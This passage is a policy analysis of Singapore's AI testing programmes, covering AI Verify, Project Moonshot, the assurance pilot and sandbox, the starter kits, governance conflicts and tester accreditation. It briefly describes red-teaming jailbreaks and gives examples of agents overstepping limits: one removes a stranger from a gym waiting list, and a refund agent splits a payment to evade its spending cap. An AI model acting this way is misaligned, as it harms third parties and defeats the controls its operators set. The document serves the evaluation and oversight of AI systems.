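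The toolkit then combines the test results and the checklist answers in a report. The AI Verify Foundation recognises a report as genuine only if the toolkit generated it and nobody has modified it. This stops a company from deleting an embarrassing page and still presenting the document as an AI Verify report. However, the company supplies the test cases and could leave out the applicants its model handles worst.

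In its 2023 primer, the AI Verify Foundation presented the toolkit as a way to check a company's claims about its system's performance. AI Verify does not set ethical standards or give systems a pass or fail, and its reports do not guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias. If a lender's report shows that its model refuses loans to 20 per cent of the men who would have repaid and 30 per cent of the women who would have, the reader has to decide whether that is acceptable.

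The AI Verify toolkit could not test generative AI in 2023. It still accepts only some models that sort cases into two categories or predict a number, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *FAQs*.

### Project Moonshot

A bank that rents a language model from OpenAI has no model file to upload, and its chatbot produces paragraphs, not predictions that the software can mark right or wrong. Project Moonshot doesn't need the file because it sends questions to the model or application over the internet, as a customer would. The user enters an access key and chooses a risk, and Moonshot runs the tests and scores the answers.

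Moonshot offers two kinds of test, benchmarks and red teaming, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2024). A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a way of marking the answers, so a company can compare two models or two versions of its chatbot. In red teaming, the tester tries to provoke a failure, for example by rewording a forbidden request until the chatbot complies. Moonshot automates some of this and, like AI Verify, produces a standard report.

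Moonshot's scores are harder to trust than AI Verify's calculated metrics. For instance, Moonshot uses another language model to judge whether a chatbot reveals confidential data. The Foundation has also adapted the AI Verify checklist for generative AI, with software that turns a company's answers into a summary report. The checklist records the company's practices but does not test its chatbot.

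The Foundation's draft Catalogue of LLM Evaluations addresses model developers more directly. It recommends a minimum set of safety tests for them to run before releasing a large language model, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. Most of the Foundation's later work has concerned the companies that use those models.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The pilot matched 17 deployers of generative AI with 16 testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) reported in May that about half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. The deployers worked in ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. All but one of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them by only a limited group of users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five customers or the public. A person was involved in the work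 of 12 of the applications.

Most of the applications summarised documents, extracted facts from them, or searched an organisation's files to answer questions. Only three used agents. Testers had to examine the whole application, and the pilot excluded checks of whether a company had followed the right procedures. The pilot therefore covered the part of assurance that the AI Verify checklist leaves out.

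IMDA and the Foundation wanted to learn how testers and deployers chose which risks to test for and designed the tests, so they did not seek access to the results. Confidentiality probably made it easier for companies to take part. As a result, the published report describes how people tested 17 applications, but not how many failed, how badly, or what their owners fixed.

Each deployer began by naming the risks that mattered most to it. The choices varied widely, as did the measures that testers used:

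| Deployer and application | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview, screening of job candidates | Unfair bias | Ratios between groups' results, by sex, by race and by both together |
| Changi Airport, public chatbot | Refusing questions it should answer | Share of refusals that fell within the chatbot's remit |
| Standard Chartered, emails to wealthy clients | Inaccurate statements | Rate of invented or contradictory statements |
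| Tookitaki, anti-money-laundering assistant | Errors in written case narratives | Whether key names, dates and amounts were present and correct |

Companies that considered their own circumstances sometimes found risks that a general test would miss. CheckMate, which runs a service for checking suspicious messages, worried that scammers would trick the service into labelling a fraud as genuine. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves public agencies and utilities in Malaysia, wanted to avoid offending religious and racial sensitivities there. Its tester, AIDX, wrote attacks specific to that setting.

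Ready-made benchmarks were therefore of limited use. Testers rarely used them except to check public-facing applications for harmful content, and 13 of the 17 teams had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. These findings are the strongest support in Singapore's record for the claim that testing requires the knowledge of the firms that use AI. But letting those firms choose what to test has a weakness, because a deployer could overlook a serious risk, and the teams tested only some of the risks they had identified.

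The tests were also small. Planning took so long that most testers had time for only a few hundred test cases. If a chatbot gave a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, a test of 300 questions would have about a 26 per cent chance of catching at least one. If it did so once in 100 questions, the chance would be 95 per cent.

Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, wrote in the Foundation's report that about 10,000 prompts would catch a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99 per cent confidence. That level of confidence requires about 92,000 prompts, and 10,000 would catch the failure only 63 per cent of the time. Two testers in the pilot ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases.

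### A hospital's summaries, from risk to result

AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes, from start to finish, the test of an application built by Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore. The application summarised reports of colonoscopies and of the tissue samples that doctors took during them, using a specially adapted version of Anthropic's Claude accessed through a government platform. It listed facts such as the number and size of a patient's polyps, then used American clinical guidelines to recommend when the patient should have another colonoscopy.

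The hospital was mainly concerned that the application might get a clinical fact wrong or that its recommendation might depart from the guidelines. It also had doubts about the ready-made score it was using to judge the summaries automatically. Such a score can give every fact equal weight, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps could still score well. The hospital wanted to stop checking every summary by hand, which required a score that matched its doctors' judgments.

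Its tester, the consultancy SoftServe, separated the facts from the recommendation. The hospital changed its instructions to the model so that the application also produced eight key facts in a fixed format. Clinical experts and hospital staff supplied the correct answers for about 100 anonymised sets of reports, and the team planned five tests:

- Test A compared the application's eight facts with the experts' answers.
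- Test B compared its recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
- Test C looked for contradictions among the facts, such as a summary that recorded no adenomas (polyps that can turn cancerous) but gave a size for the largest one.
- Test D ran the extracted facts through the guidelines, which SoftServe had written as a short program, to see whether the recommendation followed from them.
- Test E would have checked the experts' answers for consistency in the same way, but the team did not run it during the pilot.

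The tests measured the accuracy of each fact and of the recommendation. The scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe released some of what they learned. Sometimes the application gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Under the guidelines, a patient with seven small adenomas should return after three years, as should a patient with a single adenoma of 10 millimetres or more. If the application records a 12-millimetre adenoma as 8 millimetres in a patient with seven adenomas, the recommendation is still three years, so Test A catches the mistake but Test B misses it. In a patient with only that one adenoma, Test A would also catch the mistake, which could extend the wait to between seven and ten years.

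SoftServe also found that extracting the facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than asking for all eight at once, as the hospital had done, which suggested a way to improve the application's design. The test took the hospital and SoftServe about 30 hours of work. A government team would probably not have written it alone, because it depended on the hospital's records and its doctors' judgement.

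A hundred cases are too few to justify removing the doctors' checks. If the application made the right recommendation in 97 of them, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 92 and 99 per cent. With 970 out of 1,000, the range would narrow to roughly 96 to 98 per cent. The team suggested that future work might need about 1,000 examples, but an expert has to supply the correct answer for each one.

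### Experts and automated judges

The pilot's participants found that they needed human experts at every stage, from choosing the risks to interpreting the results, and especially in defining measures. Many testers check whether an answer is "faithful" to its source document, which may mean either that the document supports the answer or only that it does not contradict it. If a bank's chatbot promises to waive a fee that the document never mentions, the answer passes only the second test. Someone who understands the bank's obligations has to choose which test to use.

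Experts' time is expensive, and the Foundation found that organisations underestimated how much of it they would need. Testers therefore often used a language model as a judge, giving it each question and answer with marking instructions. Automated judges and human reviewers were each used in at least 13 of the 17 cases. A language model can mark thousands of answers, and it assesses qualities such as the politeness of a reply or the fluency of a translation better than simple word-matching does.

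A judge's errors can badly distort a result when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 20 of them are wrong. A judge that catches 80 per cent of wrong answers, and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of correct ones, will flag 65 answers, of which only 16 are wrong. A company that trusted the judge would think its chatbot failed more than three times as often as it did, and would still overlook four errors.

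Leigh Bates of PwC, one of the testing firms, warned that judges depend heavily on the wording of their instructions, and that people can't easily see why a judge reached its verdict. A judge might also favour answers from a model of its own family, although Bates had not seen this happen in PwC's tests. Most testers who used judges compared a sample of the verdicts with human ones. In the hospital's case, SoftServe could also reduce the problem by checking facts and guideline rules with ordinary programs. Such programs work less well for assessing a chatbot's tone or whether a joke about religion is offensive.

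Shameek Kundu, the Foundation's executive director, concluded that the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust", according to The Straits Times.

### The sandbox and the first starter kit

The Foundation and IMDA continued the arrangement as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*. Applicants must add to what IMDA and the Foundation already know, for example by testing an agent or working in an industry that the pilot missed. Testers must understand the difference between testing a model and testing an application.

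AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 cases for 2026, including accounting agents, a chatbot for children and a voice chatbot for medical students. Three organisations from the pilot took part again, which suggests that they found the exercise useful. One was Changi General Hospital, this time with a chatbot that gives doctors clinical guidance. The organisers choose cases for their novelty, so the sandbox can't show how common any fault is among Singapore's AI applications.

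IMDA turned the lessons into voluntary guidance, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). It consulted on a draft in mid-2025, received comments from more than 60 companies, and published version 1.0 in January 2026. A company using the kit first identifies the risks that apply to its application and sets a passing mark for each, then runs the tests, and finally decides whether the results are good enough for launch.

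The kit covers five risks: invented or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, harmful content, leaks of sensitive data, and attacks that trick the application into ignoring its safety instructions. The draft did not cover biased decisions. For harmful content and data leaks, IMDA advises companies to also check for excessive caution, because a chatbot can avoid leaks by refusing every question.

IMDA separates output tests, which use the application as a customer would, from component tests, which examine its parts. If a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong fee for early repayment, an output test reveals the wrong answer. A component test can then show whether the chatbot retrieved an old document or misread the right one, which the bank needs to know to fix the fault.

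IMDA rejected a universal passing mark because a medical application needs greater accuracy than a general enquiry service. This reasoning is sound for accuracy but weaker for some other risks. For example, no company in any industry should accept a chatbot that gives one customer's account details to another. IMDA could have set a minimum standard for such cases and left the rest to each company.

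IMDA also listed ready-made benchmarks for companies to use, some of which were already available, such as a test for harmful content in a Western context from the industry group MLCommons. In January IMDA was still developing five others on the list, which covered general facts about Singapore and South-East Asia, Singaporean law, and harmful content in the local and regional context. It planned to add these to Moonshot from 2026. IMDA recommended no benchmark for bias or data leaks, because what counts as fair treatment or sensitive data depends on the application.

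### Testing how an agent reached its result

An agent can do harm while completing its task. One agent, trying to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed a stranger from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent had booked the class could have recorded a success.

IMDA released its second guide, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, on 14 October 2026. Ng Cher Pong said testers would look at both the outcome and how the agent had arrived at it, according to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*. The guide has four steps, which AsiaOne listed. They might work as follows for a shop's refund agent, which can read customers' orders and repay up to S$100 without approval:

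1. **Identify the risks.** The shop notes that the agent could repay the wrong person, exceed its limit or read other customers' records.
2. **Design the tests.** A tester creates invented orders, including one for S$180 from a customer who insists on an immediate refund.
3. **Analyse the results and logs.** The tester checks that the right customer got the right sum, then reads the record of every action. An agent that split the S$180 into two payments of S$90 would have satisfied the customer and broken its limit.
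4. **Monitor and retest.** The shop watches live refunds for unusual patterns and repeats the tests when it changes the agent's instructions, tools or model.

In the third step, the tester looks at which tools the agent used, what information it opened, what it decided, whether it stayed within its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. If the agent tried to pay S$180 and the payment system blocked it, the shop's money was safe, but the tester has learned that the agent will attempt forbidden payments. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that reviewers in a joint exercise on agents by several AI safety institutes similarly found that marking each task pass or fail was too crude.

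All of this depends on good records. In four of the pilot's 17 cases, testers had trouble because the application did not keep a detailed enough trace of its intermediate steps. If an agent takes 40 actions per task, 500 test tasks produce 20,000 actions to review, so a tester will probably need software or an automated judge to pick out the suspicious ones, and the judge's errors matter here too.

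More than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, advised on the guide, along with government agencies and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Google sells agents and also helps to steer the Foundation. The advice to inspect an agent's actions as well as its result makes tests harder to pass, so industry's involvement doesn't seem to have weakened the guidance on this point. The critics' concern applies more to the passing marks, which IMDA left to each company in the earlier kit.

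### Reusable tests and process guidance

Another government could copy some of these products as software, while others would give it only a method to follow:

| Product | What others can run | What they have to design or judge themselves |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Tests of fairness, robustness and explainability for predictive models | Test data, acceptable results, and all evidence for the other eight principles |
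| Project Moonshot | Benchmarks and automated red teaming for language models and their applications | Questions specific to the application, and whether the automated judge is right |
| Pilot and sandbox | Very little, though the published cases describe measures and methods | Test data, which mostly belongs to the deployer |
| Starter kit for language-model applications | The listed benchmarks that are available | Risks, most test cases and every passing mark |
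| Starter kit for agents | Mainly a procedure, with case studies | The test environment, tasks, permissions and review of the logs |

The most reusable tests are for predictive models and for harmful content in chatbots. For agents, IMDA has mainly produced good instructions for building tests. Supporters can reasonably argue that no government could supply a finished agent test, because each test has to match the agent's tools and permissions. IMDA could still build a few standard environments, such as a simulated shop or office, and let testers add their client's rules, so that different companies' agents face some of the same traps.

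Standard environments would also make test results more consistent. Participants in the pilot wanted two testers to reach the same result on the same system. Singapore has since proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming to make results easier to compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. The published cases can't show how far testers agree. Changi Airport had two testers, but Guardrails AI simulated passengers with unusual questions while PRISM Eval tried to provoke harmful answers. The Foundation could ask two firms to independently test the same application for the same risks, then publish how many faults each one missed.

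IMDA could also test whether the agent guide would have helped testers catch past failures. Engineers could rebuild the gym's booking system with its weakness intact and give the agent to several testers who had not heard of the incident. Half would follow the guide, as in a trial of Veritas with planted faults, and IMDA could compare how many in each half noticed the agent removing someone from the list.

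The 30 published cases could supply evidence from real applications if the Foundation collected and published totals of faults found and fixed, as MAS could for banks. Each deployer could also have experts review a random sample of live outputs months later. If the hospital's test had predicted errors in 3 per cent of summaries and doctors found them in 10 per cent, the Foundation would know the test had missed something and could look for the cause.

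## How widely the tools are used and what they changed

Supporters of writing tests with industry expect firms to use the methods they helped write. The membership numbers that officials often cite do not measure use, because a bank can join a consortium without ever running its software. A bank that does run it might test one old credit model once, or every new lending model before launch. Borrowers benefit only if the bank acts on the results, for example by correcting or withdrawing a model that refuses reliable applicants.

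MAS and IMDA have published figures on consortium membership and trials of the tools, but not on routine use or on systems that companies changed because of a test.

| | Finance (Veritas) | Wider economy (AI Verify and its successors) |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | 17 members in November 2019, 25 in May 2020, 27 in February 2022, 31 in June 2023 | More than 60 general members in June 2023, 200 members in the year to March 2025 |
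| Tried the tools or took part in tests | 7 institutions by June 2023 | 17 deployers in the 2025 pilot, 13 sandbox cases listed for 2026 |
| Used the tools routinely | No figure | No figure |
| Changed or withdrew a system | No figure | No figure |

### Who joined

When MAS (2019) announced Veritas, 14 of the 17 members were financial institutions. The other three were MAS itself, EY and SGInnovate, a government-owned company that supports start-ups. The Asian Banker reported that eight more members had joined by May 2020, and growth then slowed. The later totals include suppliers such as Accenture and the software company Truera, so banks do not account for the whole rise from 17 to 31 members.

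The AI Verify Foundation grew faster. IMDA said in its 2024/25 annual report, *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*, that the Foundation's membership had tripled to 200 global and local companies. The group of premier members that steers the Foundation has also grown, to nine, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It now includes Amazon Web Services, Dell and Resaro, and no longer includes Aicadium.

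Besides companies that use AI on customers, the members include trade associations, such as the Asia Internet Coalition, and A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. Many others, including Advai, Armilla and BABL AI, sell AI testing, risk or compliance services. They have a reason to join because many other members are potential clients, so their presence is better evidence of a growing market for testers than of testing by companies that use AI.

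The insurer AIA is closer to what supporters have in mind, since it said membership would enable it to apply rigorous AI testing. But Beamery, which makes hiring software, said on the AI Verify Foundation's page for general members that it had already put its algorithms through an outside fairness audit, so membership did not prompt that audit.

### Who tried the tools

By June 2023, seven of the consortium's 31 members had piloted the Veritas method within their own governance procedures, according to MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Releases Toolkit For Responsible Use* (2023). They were BNY Mellon, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Singlife, Standard Chartered and United Overseas Bank. Five of them were among the 14 financial institutions that joined at the start.

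Bank of China was one of the toolkit's two main developers, but MAS does not name it among the banks that tested the toolkit or those that piloted the method. The bank may have used the software without disclosing it, but its case shows why helping to develop a tool is poor evidence of using it.

Google ran a rarer kind of trial by applying the FEAT assessment methods to a working product, the system that detects fraudulent payments on Google Pay in India. MAS reported that Google had shared what it learned about matching its own AI principles to the methods, but did not mention any faults that the assessment found. The trial did not cover Google's frontier models.

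Figures for trials outside finance are vaguer. According to iTnews Asia's *IMDA sets up AI Verify Foundation*, the 2022 pilot of AI Verify "attracted the interest of" more than 50 companies, which could mean anything from making an inquiry to running a full test. The 17 deployers in the 2025 pilot did test their applications, but they were not required to use the government's software. The Foundation lets participants in the sandbox that followed use other tools, but asks them to explain why. Digital Watch described the sandbox as a place to test against shared benchmarks, which seems to overstate how uniform the testing is.

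IMDA also reported more than 30,000 downloads of Project Moonshot, but that figure does not show how many people or organisations use it. A company that reinstalls the software every night on an automated server adds 365 downloads a year, so about 80 such servers could produce the whole total in one year. Activity in the public code repositories can show which programmers report bugs and contribute tests, but a bank can copy the code and run it privately for years without leaving a trace there.

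Stronger evidence comes from Microsoft, which built Moonshot's red-teaming modules into PyRIT, its free tool for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. Microsoft's engineers evidently thought the code worth reusing. Microsoft also helps to steer the Foundation, so it was adopting something it had a hand in. MAS has worked with IBM and SAS, which sell software to banks, to build the Veritas toolkit into their products. A bank that buys one of those products could run Veritas tests without having taken part in the consortium, so the tools may spread further because they are convenient than because firms helped to write them.

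None of these numbers comes with a total to compare it against. IMDA found that the share of companies using AI rose between 2023 and 2024 from 44 to 62.5 per cent among larger companies and from 4.2 to 14.5 per cent among small and medium-sized ones. Singapore has roughly 300,000 small and medium-sized companies, so if the survey is representative, more than 40,000 of them were using AI in 2024. IMDA's published results cover plans for training staff and buying new tools but not whether companies test their AI. Adding that question to the next survey would cost very little.

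### What banks do routinely

The best evidence on routine practice comes from MAS's mid-2024 review of selected banks, whose findings it published that December in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*. MAS wanted to collect good practices for other firms to follow, so its account may be more flattering than one based on a random sample. It did not say how many banks it examined, and it described its findings with words such as "most", "some" and "a few".

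Most of the banks kept a formal inventory of their AI, although a small number still used spreadsheets, which can easily go out of date. One bank had independent staff validate every AI system before launch. Most others did this only for riskier systems and had the developers' colleagues, usually a different team in the same unit, review the rest.

Where AI could seriously affect individuals, most banks formally assessed whether it systematically disadvantaged particular groups. When they needed to measure the disadvantage, they usually used fairness metrics. MAS gave the metrics in the Veritas toolkit as an example but did not say how many banks had used the toolkit.

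All the banks monitored AI systems after launch, generally against limits set in advance. Some also had an early-warning threshold so staff could act before a model deteriorated badly. A few had "kill switches" for critical uses such as trading. MAS listed retraining, redevelopment and decommissioning as possible responses to a problem, but did not say how often banks had used any of them.

The banks in the review did test AI routinely, but it is much harder to credit the consortium for this. Most had adapted controls they already applied to financial and statistical models, and MAS itself cited guidance on validating such models that the US Federal Reserve had issued in 2011, seven years before FEAT. International banks also answer to several regulators. On fairness, MAS listed its own principles beside similar ones from the Dutch central bank and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. A bank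 may therefore check its lending model for bias because of Veritas, Hong Kong's principles, or a head office requirement.

The review's findings on generative AI are also dated. In 2024 the banks mostly used it to help staff with tasks such as summarising documents, and avoided using it directly with customers. MAS has published no comparable review since.

MAS based its proposed AI guidelines on the review's 2024 findings and on discussions with firms, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The banks' practices therefore influenced what MAS now expects of the whole sector, though this is an effect on the rules and not on any particular AI system.

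In 2023 MAS said that the consortium would help more institutions adopt Veritas in the coming years, and the workgroup it announced in March 2026 is also meant to encourage adoption. By then the reasons to adopt were changing. In *From principles to practice*, the law firm Hogan Lovells thought MAS increasingly likely to examine AI governance in its routine inspections. Since MAS issued the final guidelines in October 2026, a bank that adopts the consortium's handbook may simply be preparing for supervision. What banks did before then is therefore better evidence of whether co-writing leads to voluntary use.

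### Changes that followed a test

Neither MAS nor IMDA has published the number of AI systems that companies corrected, delayed or withdrew because of a test. AI Verify Foundation does ask companies that have used AI Verify to describe the experience, including any actions they took afterwards, in a questionnaire on the web page for its *AI Assurance Roundtable*. The replies would be a skewed sample, because companies that volunteer answers are likely to be proud of their testing, but a published list of actions would still be more informative than the number of members.

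Officials sometimes generalize from individual tests. IMDA said the trial at Changi General Hospital showed that language models could safely support decisions on follow-up for patients with polyps. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a trial that used about 100 sets of reports and whose scores are confidential.

A count of withdrawn systems would miss some of the benefit of testing, because a bank that knows its validators will compare refusal rates may collect better data from the start and have its model pass at the first attempt. If MAS reported that only two lending models in 500 had failed, the reason could be careful design or an easy test. Someone would have to look at what happened to the applicants to find out which.

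### Influence abroad

IMDA has also promoted its work through other countries' frameworks. It has aligned the AI Verify testing framework with three international documents:

- The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing risks.
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, against which auditors can certify it.
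- The Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 for developers of advanced AI.

This kind of mapping matches each requirement in one document to its nearest equivalent in another. For example, a hospital seeking certification under ISO/IEC 42001 could reuse dated records of its AI Verify safety tests as part of its evidence that it manages risks. This would save the hospital work and remove a reason to ignore Singapore's framework.

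Mappings do not show that anyone uses AI Verify. Singapore had good reason to align its framework with the American one even if no American company was interested. Compatibility can also give a false impression of rigour. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company could hold one while its chatbot gives customers wrong answers. A foreign regulator accepting an AI Verify report in place of its own paperwork would be stronger evidence of influence.

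Singapore's influence is clearer in South-East Asia. IMDA worked with other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) on the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the group published in 2024 and later extended to generative AI. Governments with very different legal systems agreed on the text, which suggests that other countries can readily adopt Singapore's approach as policy. The guide is voluntary, and governments' adoption of it does not show that a bank in Jakarta or Manila tests its models any differently.

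### How to measure the effect

MAS could find out fairly easily how widely banks use the Veritas measures, because most of the banks in its review already recorded each AI system's purpose, risk rating and approvals. It could ask every bank which lending models it had tested with the measures before October 2026, then compare consortium members with non-members of similar size. If members had used the measures on 60% of their lending models and non-members on 15%, supporters would have good evidence for their claim. Similar rates would suggest that helping to write the method had made little difference.

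Finding out whether testing reduces harm is harder. IMDA made a related comparison in *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future* for 2023/24, reporting that productivity grew 3 percentage points faster in small and medium-sized companies that took up digital tools under a government grant than in those that did not. Ambitious companies may be more likely to apply for grants, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. A study of AI testing would face the same problem, and would have to measure harm at companies that test and companies that don't, both before and after the testing.

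Suppose IMDA followed two sets of customer chatbots, matched by industry and number of users. Among companies that adopted its testing kit, serious errors fell from 45 to 40 per 10,000 conversations. Among companies that did not, they fell from 62 to 60. The adopters' rate fell by 5 and the others' by 2, so the kit could have prevented at most 3 errors per 10,000 conversations. Comparing only the final figures would give an estimate of 20, mostly because the adopters had a lower error rate to begin with.

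IMDA could not rely on companies to count their own errors, because those that test more carefully would find more and look worse. Independent reviewers would have to read a random sample of conversations from companies that use the tools and companies that don't, without knowing which group each conversation came from. The main obstacle would be getting non-users to cooperate. IMDA has no power to compel them, but it could offer them the reviewers' findings in return for access.

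The sandbox could make the comparison fairer still. The Foundation says it is working towards paying part of deployers' testing fees. If more companies apply than it can fund, it could choose by lottery which are tested now and which wait six months, then compare the two groups just before the second group's tests begin. The groups would then differ in ambition and prior habits only by chance.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the pilot and sandbox, which have published 30 cases between them. If one in ten untested applications had a serious failure during those six months, and testing halved that risk, IMDA would need about 435 applications in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing error rates in sampled conversations would probably require far fewer applications, because each one would contribute hundreds of observations instead of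 a single yes or no.

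## Who sets the standards and who pays the testers

A test protects customers only if a bad system can fail it and the tester is willing to report the failure. Critics of voluntary consortia expect member companies to favour easy tests and testers to be lenient with paying clients. Singapore's charters, board lists and investment records show who has the opportunity and incentive to do either, but they are not evidence that anyone has.

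### Votes at the AI Verify Foundation

The AI Verify Foundation's membership charter sets up a governing committee on which each premier member has one representative and one vote. The representatives elect the chair, who can appoint more people to the committee but cannot give them votes. The committee advises on strategy and membership, and sets the direction for which testing tools the Foundation develops next. The committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise.

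IMDA is one of nine premier members, each with one vote. IBM has owned Red Hat since 2019, so IBM and its subsidiary together have two votes. Six representatives make a quorum and a majority of those present can decide, so four companies could pass a proposal that IMDA opposed.

IMDA has a stronger power outside the committee, because it owns the Foundation. A sole owner can normally replace the directors, and under the charter, premier and general members have none of the rights that company law gives to members of such a company. The companies' votes therefore matter most on questions that IMDA would not bother to contest, which could easily include dull technical choices such as which error rate a standard report displays first.

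The charter leaves each member's obligations to a separate agreement with the Foundation, so it does not show how much of the budget, if any, comes from the companies on the committee.

General members have no vote on the committee. The AI Verify Foundation has collected statements from a wide range of them, including OpenAI, Meta, Tencent and several banks. The members also include research organisations such as A*STAR, Temasek Polytechnic and two AI safety non-profits, FAR.AI and Concordia AI. The recording industry has at least four members, including its global trade body, IFPI, and uses its statements to defend copyright. No statement is attributed to a trade union or consumer association, although some do not identify their author. No member represents job applicants, for example, although several sell software that screens them.

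Business is also well represented on IMDA's board. The 2024/25 annual report lists 19 members, 13 of them from companies and investment firms, one of them an adjunct professor, and none from a union or consumer group. Two worked for Prudential and ST Engineering, general members of the Foundation. The chairman, Russell Tham, was an executive at Temasek, a state-owned investment company. Temasek's AI subsidiary, Aicadium, was a founding premier member and told IMDA it was committed to developing laboratories for third-party AI testing.

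An agency that promotes the digital economy has good reason to put business people on its board. But a tenant or job applicant who thought a fairness test was too weak would have to rely on officials to make that argument for them.

### MAS as supervisor and promoter

MAS kept firmer control of its consortia. It convened and led them, and it can issue guidelines to banks without a member vote. But the interests represented were narrower than at the Foundation, and nobody on the FEAT committee represented borrowers or policyholders. The clearest outside voice in the later consortia was Gradient Institute, which helped write the fairness method.

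MAS also supervises banks while trying to make Singapore more attractive to them, and these two jobs can conflict. It offers grants for financial innovation, and in 2026 it opened an institute to speed up the adoption of new financial technology, starting with AI, according to MAS's *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026). An official who wanted a compulsory limit on bias in lending models might have to persuade colleagues whose task is to get banks to use more AI.

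The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated their safety until 1974, when Congress voted to split it and create the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, largely because critics thought that promotion had weakened regulation. In 1996, after a fatal crash in Florida, Congress also removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties.

MAS's record in other areas shows that a regulator can be strict with an industry it also promotes. In 2016 it shut down the Singapore operations of two Swiss private banks, BSI and Falcon, over money linked to 1MDB, a looted Malaysian state fund. A financial centre depends on its reputation, so punishing a corrupt bank can help MAS both regulate the industry and promote it. MAS has less incentive to punish a bank for a biased lending model, because the applicants the model wrongly refuses may never find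 out and foreign investors are unlikely to care.

### The state's stake in Anthropic

Singapore's government is an investor in Anthropic, one of the frontier developers whose models it plans to help evaluate. Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*, reported that GIC, the sovereign wealth fund, first invested in the company in September 2025, in a US$13 billion fundraising round. GIC then led a US$30 billion round in February 2026. Eight months later, MDDI signed its testing agreement with Anthropic.

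The government is also a customer of Anthropic. More than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, use the company's programming tool, Claude Code.

Suppose evaluators working with the ministry found that a new Claude model could break into bank networks, and publishing the finding would delay the model's release. GovTech might have to wait for a better tool. The state could also lose money if GIC still holds its Anthropic shares, which could fall within minutes of the news because the company went public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

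GIC also has reason to want thorough tests, since a fund that invests for decades would probably prefer an early warning to a disaster that ruined the company. GIC's own managers choose its investments, and the researchers who would run the tests do not work for GIC and may not know or care what it owns.

Even so, outsiders would find it hard to trust a favourable result from a government with this much at stake. MDDI could reduce the doubt by letting evaluators agree with Anthropic, before any test, on what they will publish regardless of the findings. It could also disclose GIC's holding beside the results, as medical journals disclose researchers' shares in drug companies.

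### How testers become accredited

The accreditation programme that Teo announced in May 2026 is for firms that sell technical testing of generative AI as a service. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which describes the scheme as it stood shortly before the launch, lists what assessors look at:

- **Technical competence.** The Foundation checks each type of test that the firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for language-model applications.
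- **Standing.** The firm needs a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
- **Finances and operations.** The firm must be financially sustainable and have the capacity to do the work.
- **Business scope.** What the firm says it does must match what it can do.

Firms pay nothing to apply or to be accredited. Those that renew after the first 12 months may have to meet updated standards. The Foundation accredits firms only for specified skills, so a firm accredited to find invented answers in chatbots may not be accredited to test whether an agent overspends. Accreditation does not cover audits of a company's procedures or continuous monitoring. If a bank updates the model behind its chatbot a week after an accredited firm tests it, the bank cannot rely on the old result.

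The first five accredited firms already knew the Foundation well. Four of them, AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, Resaro and Vulcan, tested nine of the 13 applications in the latest group of sandbox cases, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The fifth, PwC Singapore, contributed a case study to IMDA's framework for agentic AI. Their experience is a good reason to accredit them. But accredited firms may also help develop the standards for technical testing, so a firm could influence the criteria it must meet at its next renewal.

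Resaro's position is the most awkward because it also has a vote on the Foundation's governing committee. The charter does not list accreditation among the committee's tasks, and Resaro may well have qualified on merit. The Foundation could remove the doubt by having people unconnected to the committee assess committee members for accreditation, and by saying so.

Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, another testing firm, said in May that accreditation would help testers prove that "there is independence". But none of the listed criteria deals with independence from clients, such as by limiting how much of a tester's income can come from one client or stopping it from selling that client advice on building the system it tests. Since 2002, American law has barred accountants from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The ban followed the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had also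 earned large consulting fees from it.

### Who hires the tester

Testers in the sandbox may charge the deployer a fee or work for free. The AI Verify Foundation acknowledges that testers may use the sandbox to win paid work, particularly after an earlier free test. Testers hoping for paid work have a reason to please the client. IMDA and the Foundation plan to subsidise the deployer, on conditions that include carrying out the tests in Singapore.

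Deployers can also refuse to let industry regulators observe their sandbox tests. This option probably attracts companies that would otherwise stay away, but regulators are then likely to see mainly the applications whose owners are most confident.

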